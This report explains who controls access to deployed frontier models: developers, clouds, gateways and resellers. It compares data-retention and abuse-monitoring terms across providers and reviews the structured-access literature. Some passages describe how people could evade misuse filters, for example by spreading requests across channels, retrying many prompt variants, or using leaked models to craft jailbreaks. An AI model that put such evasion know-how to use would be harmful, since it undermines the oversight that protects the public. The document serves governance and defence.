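# Who controls access to deployed frontier AI models: developers, clouds, gateways and governments

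## How a request reaches a frontier model, and who stands in between

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The developer, the company that trained the model, rarely gives out copies. It keeps the model on machines that it or a close partner runs, and people use the model by sending text over the internet and getting text back. Much of this traffic goes through an intermediary, a company that passes on access from the developer to the end user. Intermediaries range from cloud companies as large as Amazon to small resellers that the developer has never heard of. Each has some practical control over the model, because all of them can turn customers away and most can see what customers send.

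### Weights, keys and logs

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights onto suitable chips and using them to do calculations on the user's text. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can do this without permission. Developers of closed models therefore share the weights with only a few partners, while others, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish theirs for anyone to download. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework from the non-profit Partnership on AI, separates "open access", where the public gets at least the weights, from restricted access, where customers use the model without possessing it and the provider can limit and monitor their use. It also warns that once the weights are out, the developer will "in effect be unable to decommission" the systems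 that others build with them. Many people also use published weights over the internet, through a company that hosts them, so the two kinds of model can feel identical to a user, but the developer can withdraw only a closed one.

Requests usually reach a frontier model through an API, the interface that software uses to send a prompt and get the answer. A customer opens an account, gives payment details and receives an API key, a long secret string that the customer's software attaches to every request. The key identifies which account to bill and which limits apply, but not who typed the prompt. A firm may use one key for a million users, and if a thief copies the key, the thief's requests at first look just like the firm's.

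Whoever receives a request can keep a log of it. The log may record only the time, the account, the model and the number of tokens, the word fragments by which the industry counts and bills text. It may also include the prompt and the answer. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and answers after it has processed the request. Microsoft offers this for highly sensitive work with Claude (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). The machine that runs the model normally still has to hold the prompt in readable form while it computes, so an automatic filter can inspect the text then. However, the provider cannot go back later and look for a pattern across many requests.

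### How access by API arose

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and experimented with holding back its weights, saying that people might use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first, then two larger ones, and released the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November. A staged release delays full access, but after the last stage the developer can no longer control who uses the model. For GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI published no weights and instead opened an API to customers from a waiting list. It said that the income would pay for research, that few outsiders had the hardware to run so large a model, and that an API made it easier to respond to misuse. At first OpenAI also vetted what customers built. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), in October 2022 it stopped making customers wait for approval of their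 applications, and in November it stopped requiring them to register, relying instead on automated and manual monitoring.

Cloud providers then began selling access to models. Microsoft sold OpenAI's through its Azure cloud, for years with exclusive rights, while Amazon opened Bedrock in 2023 to offer models from several developers, including Anthropic. GPT-5.5 was on Bedrock by June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra became generally available there in September, according to *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* that by October Bedrock offered more than a hundred models, including the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic.

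### Six channels

The most direct way to reach a frontier model is through the developer's own apps or API. Someone who uses ChatGPT, or writes software that calls OpenAI's API directly, deals only with OpenAI, which manages the account, receives the prompts and can cut off access.

A cloud platform is a large computing provider that sells access to models under its own accounts. The main ones are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Vertex AI. A bank that already rents servers from Amazon can add Anthropic's Claude to the same bill, under the security rules it already has. The cloud bills the customer, keeps a fee (about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025, on Reuters' analysis) and passes the rest to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which draws on the company's stock-market filing, puts these sales at 48% of Anthropic's revenue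 in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) gives 47%, or about $2.16 billion, for 2025, so most of the rise came before 2026. Classmethod's *Claude Platform on AWS Has Been Announced* relays Anthropic's count of more than 100,000 customers using Claude on Bedrock in April 2026. These figures cover only one developer, and revenue is an imperfect guide to traffic, but they show that the clouds are a major route to Claude.

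Inference hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI run models on their own machines for paying customers, mostly models with published weights. The host usually opens the accounts, keeps the logs and decides what to refuse without the developer's involvement. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can go to another for the same weights.

Gateways, which programmers also call routers, take requests through one API and pass them to many models or hosts. An application behind a gateway can switch from Claude to GPT by changing little more than a name in the request. OpenRouter is the best documented gateway. Aubakirova and Midha (2025), writing for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, counted over five million developers using it, with more than 300 models from more than 60 providers. They put its volume in late November 2025 at over a trillion tokens a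 day, compared with an average of about 8.6 trillion for OpenAI's whole API. Chowdhry (2026), in *OpenRouter*, reports that the company put its volume at 25 trillion tokens a week by May 2026, a fivefold rise in six months. But a trillion a day is seven trillion a week, which would make the rise about three and a half times. Growth has continued since, with tokens up 37% in October by OpenRouter's own count.

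Token counts also overstate how much frontier use passes through OpenRouter, since a token from a cheap model counts the same as one from an expensive model. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, an analysis from the research firm Sacra, estimates that Chinese models with published weights made up more than half of OpenRouter's usage by mid-2026. The gateway sends requests for those models to inference hosts, and the developer may have no part in the transaction.

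An application uses a model for a particular purpose, such as writing code or answering a shop's customers. Users see the application's brand and may never learn which model it runs on. OpenAI's services agreement lets customers build its API into their own applications and offer these to end users. Applications differ from gateways, which sell access to the models themselves, but a chat app whose main attraction is a menu of forty models could plausibly count as either.

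Unauthorised resellers sell access to a developer's model, often in countries where the developer does not. Some resell capacity from ordinary accounts, and others use stolen keys. Researchers call the undocumented services shadow APIs. To the developer, such a reseller can look like any busy customer, so estimates of the size of this trade are unreliable.

### Two ways for a cloud to sell a model

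A cloud that sells access to a model may run the weights itself or leave that to the developer. The customer gets one login and one bill either way, so these quite different arrangements look much alike.

Amazon sells Claude through two products, Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. On Bedrock, according to AWS's comparison, AWS operates the whole system, sets each customer's usage limits, and is the only data processor (a company that handles data on a customer's behalf). On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates the system and sets the limits. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* recommends Bedrock to companies that need their data to stay within Amazon's infrastructure, and the newer product to those that want every new feature on the day it appears. OpenAI's models on Bedrock are also operated by AWS. OpenAI says they run on infrastructure that AWS manages, with AWS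 in charge of access, routing and billing.

Microsoft Foundry fits this division less neatly. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, customers can choose between Azure's machines and Anthropic's, and Anthropic operates the service on both. The company that owns the machines is therefore not always the one that runs the model, and running the model matters more for control.

| Route | Whose infrastructure | Who operates the model | Who processes prompts and answers |
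|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS handles billing and identity data |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Microsoft | Anthropic | Anthropic, on Azure machines |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

InfoQ (2026) reports two exceptions to these defaults. For Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, Anthropic keeps customers' data for a time to detect misuse, so AWS is no longer the only company with access to it. In Foundry, automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's Trust and Safety staff, and the flagged text may then leave Azure even when the customer chose Azure's machines. These arrangements can confuse customers. Meyer (2026), who posted the question *Clarification Need* on Microsoft's support forum, had read that Anthropic processed the prompts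 while Microsoft managed identity, billing and the API, but still could not tell what Anthropic retained or whose terms governed it.

### One request, four companies

Suppose a programmer asks a coding app to find out why a login page fails, and the app reaches Claude through OpenRouter and Amazon. OpenRouter does use this route. On Anthropic's launch page for Claude Platform on AWS, an OpenRouter engineer describes using the product to give OpenRouter's users access to Claude. Encryption protects the text as it travels between companies, but any company that has to open the request to handle it can read the text.

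The request first reaches the coding app, which identifies the programmer by an email address and probably a payment card. The app can read the prompt and writes most of it, adding its own instructions and several files of source code to the programmer's one-line question. It can refuse the request by filtering the question or closing the account. Otherwise, it sends the full prompt on under its own API key.

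OpenRouter recognises the key as the coding app's, but it can't identify the programmer unless the app sends an identifier for her. It can read the prompt because it has to open the request to see which model the app wants and to choose a supplier. Its router makes that choice based on price, speed and reliability. OpenRouter can refuse requests by blocking the app. It is also the only company in this chain whose main business is routing requests to suppliers, so if one supplier refuses a request, it can try another.

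Next the request reaches AWS, signed with OpenRouter's credentials. AWS checks the signature, identifies the sender by OpenRouter's account, and charges that account. It is less clear whether AWS can read the prompt. Anthropic says that it processes prompts and answers itself and that AWS processes billing and identity data, while AWS describes both companies as independent data processors. The request enters through an AWS address, so the text presumably crosses AWS equipment, though neither company assigns AWS the job of examining it. AWS can refuse OpenRouter's requests by suspending its credentials.

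Anthropic, at the end of the route, has the full text and the model. It can refuse a request in three ways: the model may decline because of its training, a filter around the model may block the prompt or the answer, or Anthropic may close the account. But the account belongs to OpenRouter, so Anthropic may not know which app sent the request, let alone which programmer, and closing the account would shut out everyone who uses this route. An intermediary can ease the problem by sending a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, with every request, so that the developer can block one person without blocking the others. This works only if the app and the gateway both pass the code along.

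If OpenRouter had picked Bedrock for the same request, AWS would have run the model and processed the prompt, and Anthropic would ordinarily have seen neither the programmer nor her question. The model might still have declined to answer, because its trained refusals are part of the weights. But Anthropic would ordinarily not have been able to notice if the same user had tried forty variations of the question within a few hours.

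### Admitting, watching, withdrawing

The rest of this report follows three powers along this chain. The first is admitting users: deciding who gets an account, on what evidence of identity, and for which models. A developer that sells through others delegates much of this. It admits the gateway, the gateway admits the app, and the app admits the programmer. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required its prior review and approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. An application that only uses a model to power its features is exempt from this requirement. OpenAI stopped vetting applications in 2022, so the rule brings back advance approval, now applied to intermediaries one step up the chain.

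The second power is monitoring use, both by automatic filters that read prompts as they arrive and by investigators who search old logs. A filter needs the text only for a moment, but an investigator needs stored text, or at least a record of each request's circumstances, and some way of telling that a hundred requests came from one person. In the traced request, the coding app can see the most about the person, while Anthropic knows the most about what its model can do when misused.

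The third power is revocation, or withdrawing access, which can apply to a single user, a customer, an intermediary, a region or everyone. Some company can always revoke access to a closed model, though often less precisely than it would like. When a model's weights are published, a host can close an account, but nobody can recall the copies. Revocation depends on the other two powers. A company that cannot monitor use does not know whom to cut off, and if admission is lax, someone it cuts off can return within the hour under another name.

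## The theory: when controlling the channel makes a model safer

A developer can admit, monitor and cut off users only if it keeps the model's weights to itself. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) bases a theory of safe release on this point. At the time, advice to AI researchers mostly concerned which code, models and papers to publish. Shevlane thought this advice overlooked the fact that software is both information and a tool. Anyone who has a file of weights can copy and alter it, and on the right computer can also use it to draft an essay or sort social media posts by their politics. A developer can let people use the tool over the internet, within limits, while keeping the file. Shevlane calls this structured access.

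### Lending the tool, keeping the file

Structured access needs two sorts of control. The first sort, use controls, determines who may use the model and for what. Some use controls are part of the software, such as training the model to decline certain requests, and others are procedures. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its language model to make medical diagnoses. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want a diagnosis tool. Vetting leaves the model's knowledge of medicine intact for everyone else.

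Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. The developer keeps the weights secret and guards them against theft. It also limits how many questions each customer can ask, which slows distillation (training another model on the answers).

Holding back part of the information is a poor substitute for controlling access. Microsoft researchers who built a chatbot called DialoGPT worried that its replies were often offensive, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found replacement code online and had the whole chatbot. Shevlane argues that no amount of information permits the good uses of such a model and prevents the bad ones. Recipients can also pass information on, and the developer can't take it back.

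Developers can try to build controls into software that runs on the user's own machine. Shevlane describes weights that work properly only with a secret key, and a network so sensitive to changes that further training ruins it. But he calls this an uphill struggle, since the developer cannot watch what happens to a copy on someone else's computer. When the model stays on a server, the developer can monitor use, change the rules and withdraw a capability later.

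His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through its API. An outside company might build a chatbot for mathematics by wrapping each question in a template of sample answers, including a refusal to answer a question about politics. OpenAI received the prompts, so it could in theory notice if the company later turned its product into a general chatbot. This chain is simple, with one developer, one interface and one layer of applications, but clouds and gateways complicate it. When AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, it takes over many of the procedural controls. A limit on questions per account does little to restrain any single user if the account belongs to a gateway with thousands of users. These arrangements are still structured access, because users never get the weights, but the developer no longer sets all of the controls.

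*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places API access on a scale of six levels of openness. The scale starts with a fully closed system, which nobody outside the developer can use. It then moves through staged release, hosted access through a simple website or app, API access, and a downloadable model. It ends with a fully open system, whose training data and code are also published. More openness lets more outsiders study and audit a system, but makes its risks harder to control. Solaiman, who wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, sees drawbacks at both ends.

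She also distinguishes the form of access from gating, which means selecting who gets access. Gating works better for a hosted model than for a downloadable one, because a user approved to download a model can send the file to a friend. Even a hosted model can be controlled only until its weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

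### Correcting a release

Tests before release will miss some dangers, and others appear only when users find ways to make a model more capable, for example by connecting it to other software. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, ask what a developer can do at that point. They list five kinds of correction:

- restricting particular users or groups
- limiting how often people can use the model
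- removing a capability or feature
- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down

Developers can combine these options. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour, which lets them run agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps, without constant interruptions. Journalists then discover that an opposition group has used such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, which a shutdown would also have cut off. Milder options also make a company more likely to act early, when the evidence is still uncertain.

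All of this depends on the developer keeping control of access. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require any partner that holds the weights to carry out the developer's corrections. They also want developers to keep a record of who hosts the model and who only calls it through an API, because monitoring has to cover partners, clouds and applications as well as the developer's own systems. To restrict individual users of a third-party application, the developer would need that application to check identities and share data such as safety identifiers.

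O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a company might do nothing because a correction can break customers' products, breach service contracts and send business to a less cautious competitor. They recommend writing corrections into contracts in advance and coordinating across the industry. Both would help, but customers could still switch to a less cautious competitor.

### What a cloud can contribute

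*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments impose legal duties on compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power for training and running models. There are precedents in other industries. Banks verify customers' identities and keep records of payments, and airlines refuse boarding to passengers who break certain rules. The paper gives compute providers four roles.

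| Role | What the provider does | Feasibility, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects weights and other data from theft | Feasible against opportunistic attackers, but not against persistent experts with ample resources |
| Record keeper | Keeps records of customers and the computing power they use | Highly feasible; providers already collect much of this |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are, and what type and amount of computing they do | Likely feasible for identity and for large workloads; impossible for finer details without seeing code or data |
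| Enforcer | Cuts off customers or models that break the rules | Highly feasible for whole accounts; impossible for particular models without seeing code or data |

The paper is mainly about companies that rent out chips. Its definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, though the paper says the same roles could help governments that want to regulate those services. Amazon does both. When it rents chips to a developer, it can see the account, the hours of use and the electricity drawn, but ordinarily not what the customer's software is doing. On Bedrock, its service for ready-made models, Amazon handles the prompts itself, which removes most of the technical obstacles to switching off one model or refusing one kind of request.

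Cost and privacy are bigger problems for Bedrock than for the scheme Heim and colleagues propose. They want close checks on a small number of large companies, and they argue that privacy law is less of an obstacle because the records describe companies, not individuals. Bedrock has far more customers, and their prompts may contain medical histories, love letters or other people's source code. Checking them all thoroughly would be expensive, and reading their prompts would be intrusive.

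*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, makes a more optimistic case for extending the argument. The companies that allocate machines for training also serve users' requests, so the same duties to identify customers and keep records could in principle apply to both. That seems right for records of accounts and volumes, but it is less clear for misuse, which often depends on what a prompt means.

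### What makes a gatekeeper effective

Lawyers were thinking about this kind of control long before language models existed. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should penalise people who could prevent misconduct but neither commit it nor chiefly profit from it, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used the term "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, if a company needs an auditor's signature to sell its shares, an honest auditor can stop a fraudulent sale by refusing to sign.

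An AI intermediary meets this definition only if it can detect wrongdoing cheaply, it has a reason to refuse, and the person it refuses cannot go to another intermediary.

Misuse is hard to detect cheaply when the company that knows the user best, usually the application's developer, has no biologist to judge whether a question is dangerous. Some gateway operators also choose to keep few records. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university, set up its own gateway using a product called Portkey. The gateway limits spending, controls which models people can use, and records usage without logging its content. This protects privacy and is enough to catch overspending, but nobody can search the records later for a user who spent a month asking about nerve agents.

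The second condition is hard to meet because intermediaries earn money from the requests they pass on. The law can give them a reason to refuse by making them liable, and a developer can do so by threatening to cut off supply, as OpenAI can under its approval rule for gateways. Reputation may also help. Heim and colleagues worry most about clouds that belong to the same firm as a developer, such as Google, or have close financial ties to one, as Microsoft does with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. The cloud and the developer both gain from fast progress, so they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports to regulators. The paper suggests outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and perhaps licences for the clouds. Too much liability leads intermediaries to reject many honest customers, because they pay heavily for every misuser they admit and lose only a small fee for each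 honest customer they turn away.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. Heim and colleagues consider customers who split a large training run among several clouds to stay below a reporting threshold. They reply that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the computing power of the last. If the threshold is set just above current models, an evader would have to spread the work over more than ten large providers, and few exist. This is a good argument about training, but it doesn't apply to using a model, because a single prompt takes very little computing power. Someone can spread a hundred suspicious questions over five services in an afternoon, and each service would see only a fraction of them.

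### Checks in a row and gates side by side

The two simple calculations below, which use invented figures, show why the number of gatekeepers matters less than how they are combined.

Suppose a gateway checks each request before the developer does. The gateway catches 60% of misuse, and the developer's check would catch 50% on its own. Of 100 harmful requests, 40 get past the gateway. If the two checks are independent, the developer catches half of those 40, and together they catch 80%. If the developer's check detects only misuse that the gateway has already caught, all 40 get through and the total stays at 60%. The developer's check adds only what it catches among those 40, which can't be calculated from its overall rate of 50%.

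Two filters that scan the same text for the same warning signs are likely to catch mostly the same requests. If a gateway examines accounts and payment details while a developer examines prompts, each is more likely to catch what the other misses because they use different evidence. Adding checks also means refusing more honest requests. If two independent checks each wrongly refuse 1% of honest requests, together they refuse nearly 2%.

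A request has to pass every check on its route, but the user needs only one route. In the second illustration, three channels carry 60%, 30% and 10% of a model's traffic, and they catch 90%, 50% and 20% of misuse. If misuse is spread across the channels in the same way as other traffic, the overall rate is the weighted average:

0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 71%

If all misusers pick the weakest channel, the rate falls to 20%. Making the largest channel perfect would raise the average to 77% but would not affect these misusers. Raising the smallest channel from 20% to 50% would lift the average by only three points, to 74%, but would raise the worst case to 50%. A developer that judges its safeguards by average performance could therefore spend money on the wrong channel.

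The true figure should lie between the average and the worst case. Many people who misuse a model are careless or opportunistic and never compare channels, and the weakest channel may be slow, expensive or hard to find. But the people who do compare channels are probably more determined, and a developer has most reason to fear them.

Both illustrations also count requests rather than people. Someone who can try forty times will very probably get past a filter that catches 90% of attempts, unless a company notices the failures and closes the account. A filter is therefore much more useful when the company behind it can recognise a returning user.

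### The case against gatekeeping

Gatekeeping gives a lot of power to a few private companies. Solaiman points out that large technology firms already have the data, the computers and the means to sell AI systems. Restricted release also lets them decide how the systems behave and steer research. Most of these firms are in Western countries, but people all over the world use their systems.

Shevlane anticipates this criticism and makes two replies. The first is that developers need not make the decisions alone. Governments could set rules on access, just as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Alternatively, an independent body could run a shared platform for many developers' models and decide who may use each one.

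His second reply is that publishing a model spreads power less widely than people assume. Each user can use the model but has no say over how others use it. He compares AI to handcuffs, which could be sold everywhere without giving buyers the police's authority to arrest people. Likewise, an employee can't use an AI surveillance system to monitor the boss. This is a fair point against treating open release as a form of democracy, but it does not make structured access democratic either. Shevlane accepts that only a wider system of governance could do that. Regulation may even strengthen the largest firms because, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge, compliance costs could keep smaller competitors out.

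Gatekeepers can also exclude people arbitrarily. Solaiman notes that judgements about acceptable content vary with religion, culture and personal belief, and that a filter may not distinguish sexual material from ordinary nudity. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on companies the state enlists to police others, warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A long chain of intermediaries makes this worse, because a customer who loses access may not know which company made the decision.

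The usual answer to mistaken cutoffs is due process. Heim and colleagues call for formal rules on when a provider may cut off a customer, and a way to appeal. The graded corrections in O'Brien and colleagues' paper should help too, since a mistaken limit on prompts does less harm than a mistaken ban. These safeguards are sensible for a business that spends millions on computing, but less convincing for someone with a $20 account, because hearing an appeal would cost the provider more than the account brings in.

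Controlling the channel also limits independent research. An outside auditor who can only type questions and read answers learns much less than one who can inspect the weights. Solaiman regards an API as better for research than a simple hosted service, and researchers have used OpenAI's API to work out the undisclosed sizes of GPT-3 models. But the company being studied can close the account. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send their analysis software to the developer, which would run it on the model and return the results. Developers could also give deeper access to approved researchers who agree not to share anything that would help others copy the model.

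This would recover some of what researchers lose, but a developer might not want to approve its sharpest critics. Shevlane's proposal that governments require a minimum level of access is therefore important to the reply. Publishing the weights doesn't solve the whole problem either. Solaiman observes that the largest models need more computing power than most people have, so many researchers could download the weights but not run them.

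The most serious objection is that published weights make control of the channel irrelevant. *Beyond Training* cites an argument by Alexander that capable and efficient open models have made control through computing providers partly obsolete, because people can run these models in so many places. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their main framework, since the developer cannot enforce its restrictions. Open models can even weaken the controls on closed ones. In another of their scenarios, people use a leaked model to devise prompts that defeat the filters on a stronger closed model, and the closed model's developer has to withdraw it from everyone.

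Cloud companies may still have some control over published models, because running one for many users takes a lot of hardware, most of which they own. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could identify who is running a harmful service on a published model and switch it off, much as web hosts take down sites that sell illegal drugs. This might work against a large disinformation campaign, but it would not stop one person with a suitable computer at home. *Beyond Training* concludes that governance through intermediaries is "necessary but insufficient", which is reasonable as long as closed models can do dangerous things that published ones can't. If a published model already does a task well, a gatekeeper's refusal delays the user by only a few minutes.

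## What contracts and technical documents let developers and clouds see and do

To stop someone from misusing a closed model, a company needs the right to refuse that person and a way to notice the misuse. Contracts and usage policies provide the right. Whether anyone notices depends on how long developers and clouds store prompts, which filters they run and who may read the text, all of which they explain in technical documents. These documents changed several times in 2026, mostly because of the strongest models, and some of what Amazon told customers in June was no longer true by October.

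### How a developer's rules reach a cloud's customers

Someone who uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock buys it from AWS, but Anthropic's usage policy still applies. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports in *Layered Model Provider Acceptable Use Policy* that the AWS Service Terms incorporate each developer's policy by reference, which makes it part of the contract without reprinting it. Developers can update their policies independently, so a Bedrock customer's obligations can change even if AWS's own terms stay the same.

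A customer who deploys Claude in Microsoft Foundry accepts Anthropic's terms of use directly, according to Microsoft's page on the service. OpenAI's models, however, are among those that Microsoft sells itself, under its own product terms and code of conduct, so OpenAI may have no direct agreement with the customer.

A developer can set rules for using its model without being able to see whether customers follow them. AWS keeps Bedrock's models in accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, and it says that developers have no access to those accounts. If a Bedrock customer uses Claude to break into a hospital's network, the customer violates Anthropic's policy, but AWS would hold any evidence. For some Claude models, AWS does not store prompts either, so the only logs to search are any that the customer kept.

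A developer can make up for some of this in its own dealings with the cloud. AWS's *Data retention* explains that some developers supply a model only if Amazon has people review customers' text. Amazon then reviews the text on the developer's behalf, under an arrangement to which the customer is not a party.

AWS also enforces the rules. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email a customer whose traffic looks suspicious and ask for an explanation. If the customer breaks the rules or fails to reply, AWS may suspend its access to one model or to all of Bedrock, which could disable a product that depends on it.

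### The developers' own APIs

OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, and for longer if the law requires it or if it needs the logs to prevent harm. According to OpenAI's documentation as of 23 November 2026, the logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of classifiers, which are programs that label text by type of harm. With OpenAI's approval, customers can get one of two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and answers out of the logs. Zero data retention does the same and also overrides some settings that would store text for the customer's convenience. Exempt customers become responsible for making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

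Zero data retention covers customers' content, so OpenAI can apparently still keep classifier results and other data about each request. To save computation, its machines may also hold an encrypted numerical form of a prompt for up to 24 hours. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for a person to check, regardless of the customer's settings, because the law requires the company to report such material. OpenAI also uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests sent to OpenAI's US and European addresses, so Cloudflare handles readable text too.

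OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw an exemption from particular customers for a given model, after telling them in writing. It may then store their text in encrypted logs that nobody reads unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", it may instead keep whatever its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

Anthropic applies its strictest terms to models that it considers much more capable than earlier generations and riskier if misused. It requires storage of all prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days. For its other models, each customer's existing agreement applies, which can include zero data retention. *Covered Models* lists the models under the stricter terms, and by 24 November it included three versions each of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional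 safeguards, particularly for hacking and biology, and is on general sale, while only approved partners get Mythos 5.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored text. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A log reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

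### Amazon Bedrock

AWS both runs and monitors the models on Bedrock, on terms that vary by model. For OpenAI's closed models, it stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days. It stores all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1 for the same period, and its staff may read what the classifier flags. It stores no traffic for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer chooses. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the storage rule, perhaps because anyone can run them elsewhere without checks.

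Storing only flagged traffic leaves out the requests that evade the classifier. Suppose a customer sends 200 versions of a forbidden question and the classifier catches 199. AWS will have those 199, which is enough to identify the account, but not the one that got through, so an investigator might never learn that the customer succeeded.

Bedrock customers choose how much data retention to allow, from none to retention with human review, and Bedrock refuses requests to any model that needs more than they allow. A company can impose one setting on its whole organisation, which prevents individual teams from accepting human review to use Fable. AWS holds the text, but Anthropic decides who may use a Claude model with zero retention when it would otherwise require storage.

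AWS arrived at these terms in stages. The 3 June 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described automated checks, with no human review and no storage of prompts. It also allowed AWS to share classifier metrics with developers, a provision missing from the November version. When Fable 5 came out six days later, AWS told customers they had to opt into data sharing to use it. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), this setting sent prompts and answers to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them.

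That arrangement has ended. By 26 July Anthropic was telling Bedrock customers that the stored data stays in AWS, and by late October AWS stated that it does not share customers' content with any developer. The old setting still exists but now has the same effect as allowing review by AWS. ConductAtlas also recorded a change to the AWS Service Terms on 2 September that removed a reference to the agreement on data transfers to Anthropic. Within five months, AWS gave Fable's customers opposite answers about whether Anthropic could receive their prompts. On its current pages, AWS does not explain the change or say whether Anthropic received any text in the meantime.

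None of this affects Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic stores the data on the same terms as for its own API.

### Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud

Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models in Foundry. It promises that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI and that Foundry does not interact with any services OpenAI operates, in documentation whose latest logged change is from October 2025.

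Microsoft says its monitoring starts with classifiers that label harmful text in prompts and answers. Another system then looks for patterns, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions), and scores how serious and deliberate they seem. An AI model reviews a sample of the suspicious text, and if the result is too uncertain, an authorised employee may read the text. Microsoft emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before Microsoft suspends access.

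Only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can apply to switch off storage and human review. Automated review may continue after that. If it finds signs of serious abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again or face limits on access. Microsoft warns that detection "may be less accurate" when no person reviews the text.

itelio's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* reproduces a notice about Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. From July 2026, Copilot could also use models that OpenAI operates, starting with GPT-5.6. Microsoft planned to switch this on for eligible customers on 24 July unless their administrators acted first. An office worker who uses GPT through Microsoft may therefore be using either company's service, and the promise about Foundry covers only Microsoft's.

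The roles are reversed with Claude in Foundry, because Anthropic operates the model regardless of which company owns the machines. Microsoft gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume. It classes Anthropic's models as "Non-Microsoft Products" and says it has not evaluated them.

Anthropic stated in late November that when Claude runs on Azure's machines, Anthropic stores any retained text there, including text that its safety systems flag for review. Only data without prompts or answers, such as classifier scores, identifiers and billing records, goes to Anthropic's own systems. This is stricter than the arrangement InfoQ described in July, which allowed flagged text to leave Azure. Fable and Mythos have no Azure-hosted option, so customers who choose them in Foundry send their text to Anthropic's infrastructure.

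Google Cloud also sells Claude through the service long known as Vertex AI, which Anthropic now calls Google Cloud Agent Platform. Customers there must turn on retention to use a Covered Model, and Anthropic says the stored text stays in Google Cloud. Anthropic does not say whether its own staff, Google's or both may review that text.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI models in Foundry | Claude in Foundry | Claude on Google Cloud |
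|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the weights | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft | Anthropic | Not established |
| Who can read prompts | OpenAI | Anthropic | AWS | Microsoft | Anthropic | Not established |
| How long text is kept | 30 days by default | Covered Models: at least 30 days. Others: by agreement | OpenAI's closed models: flagged text, up to 30 days. Fable 5 and 5.1: all text, up to 30 days. Opus 4.8: none | Suspicious text only; period not given | Covered Models: at least 30 days. Others: by agreement | Covered Models: at least 30 days |
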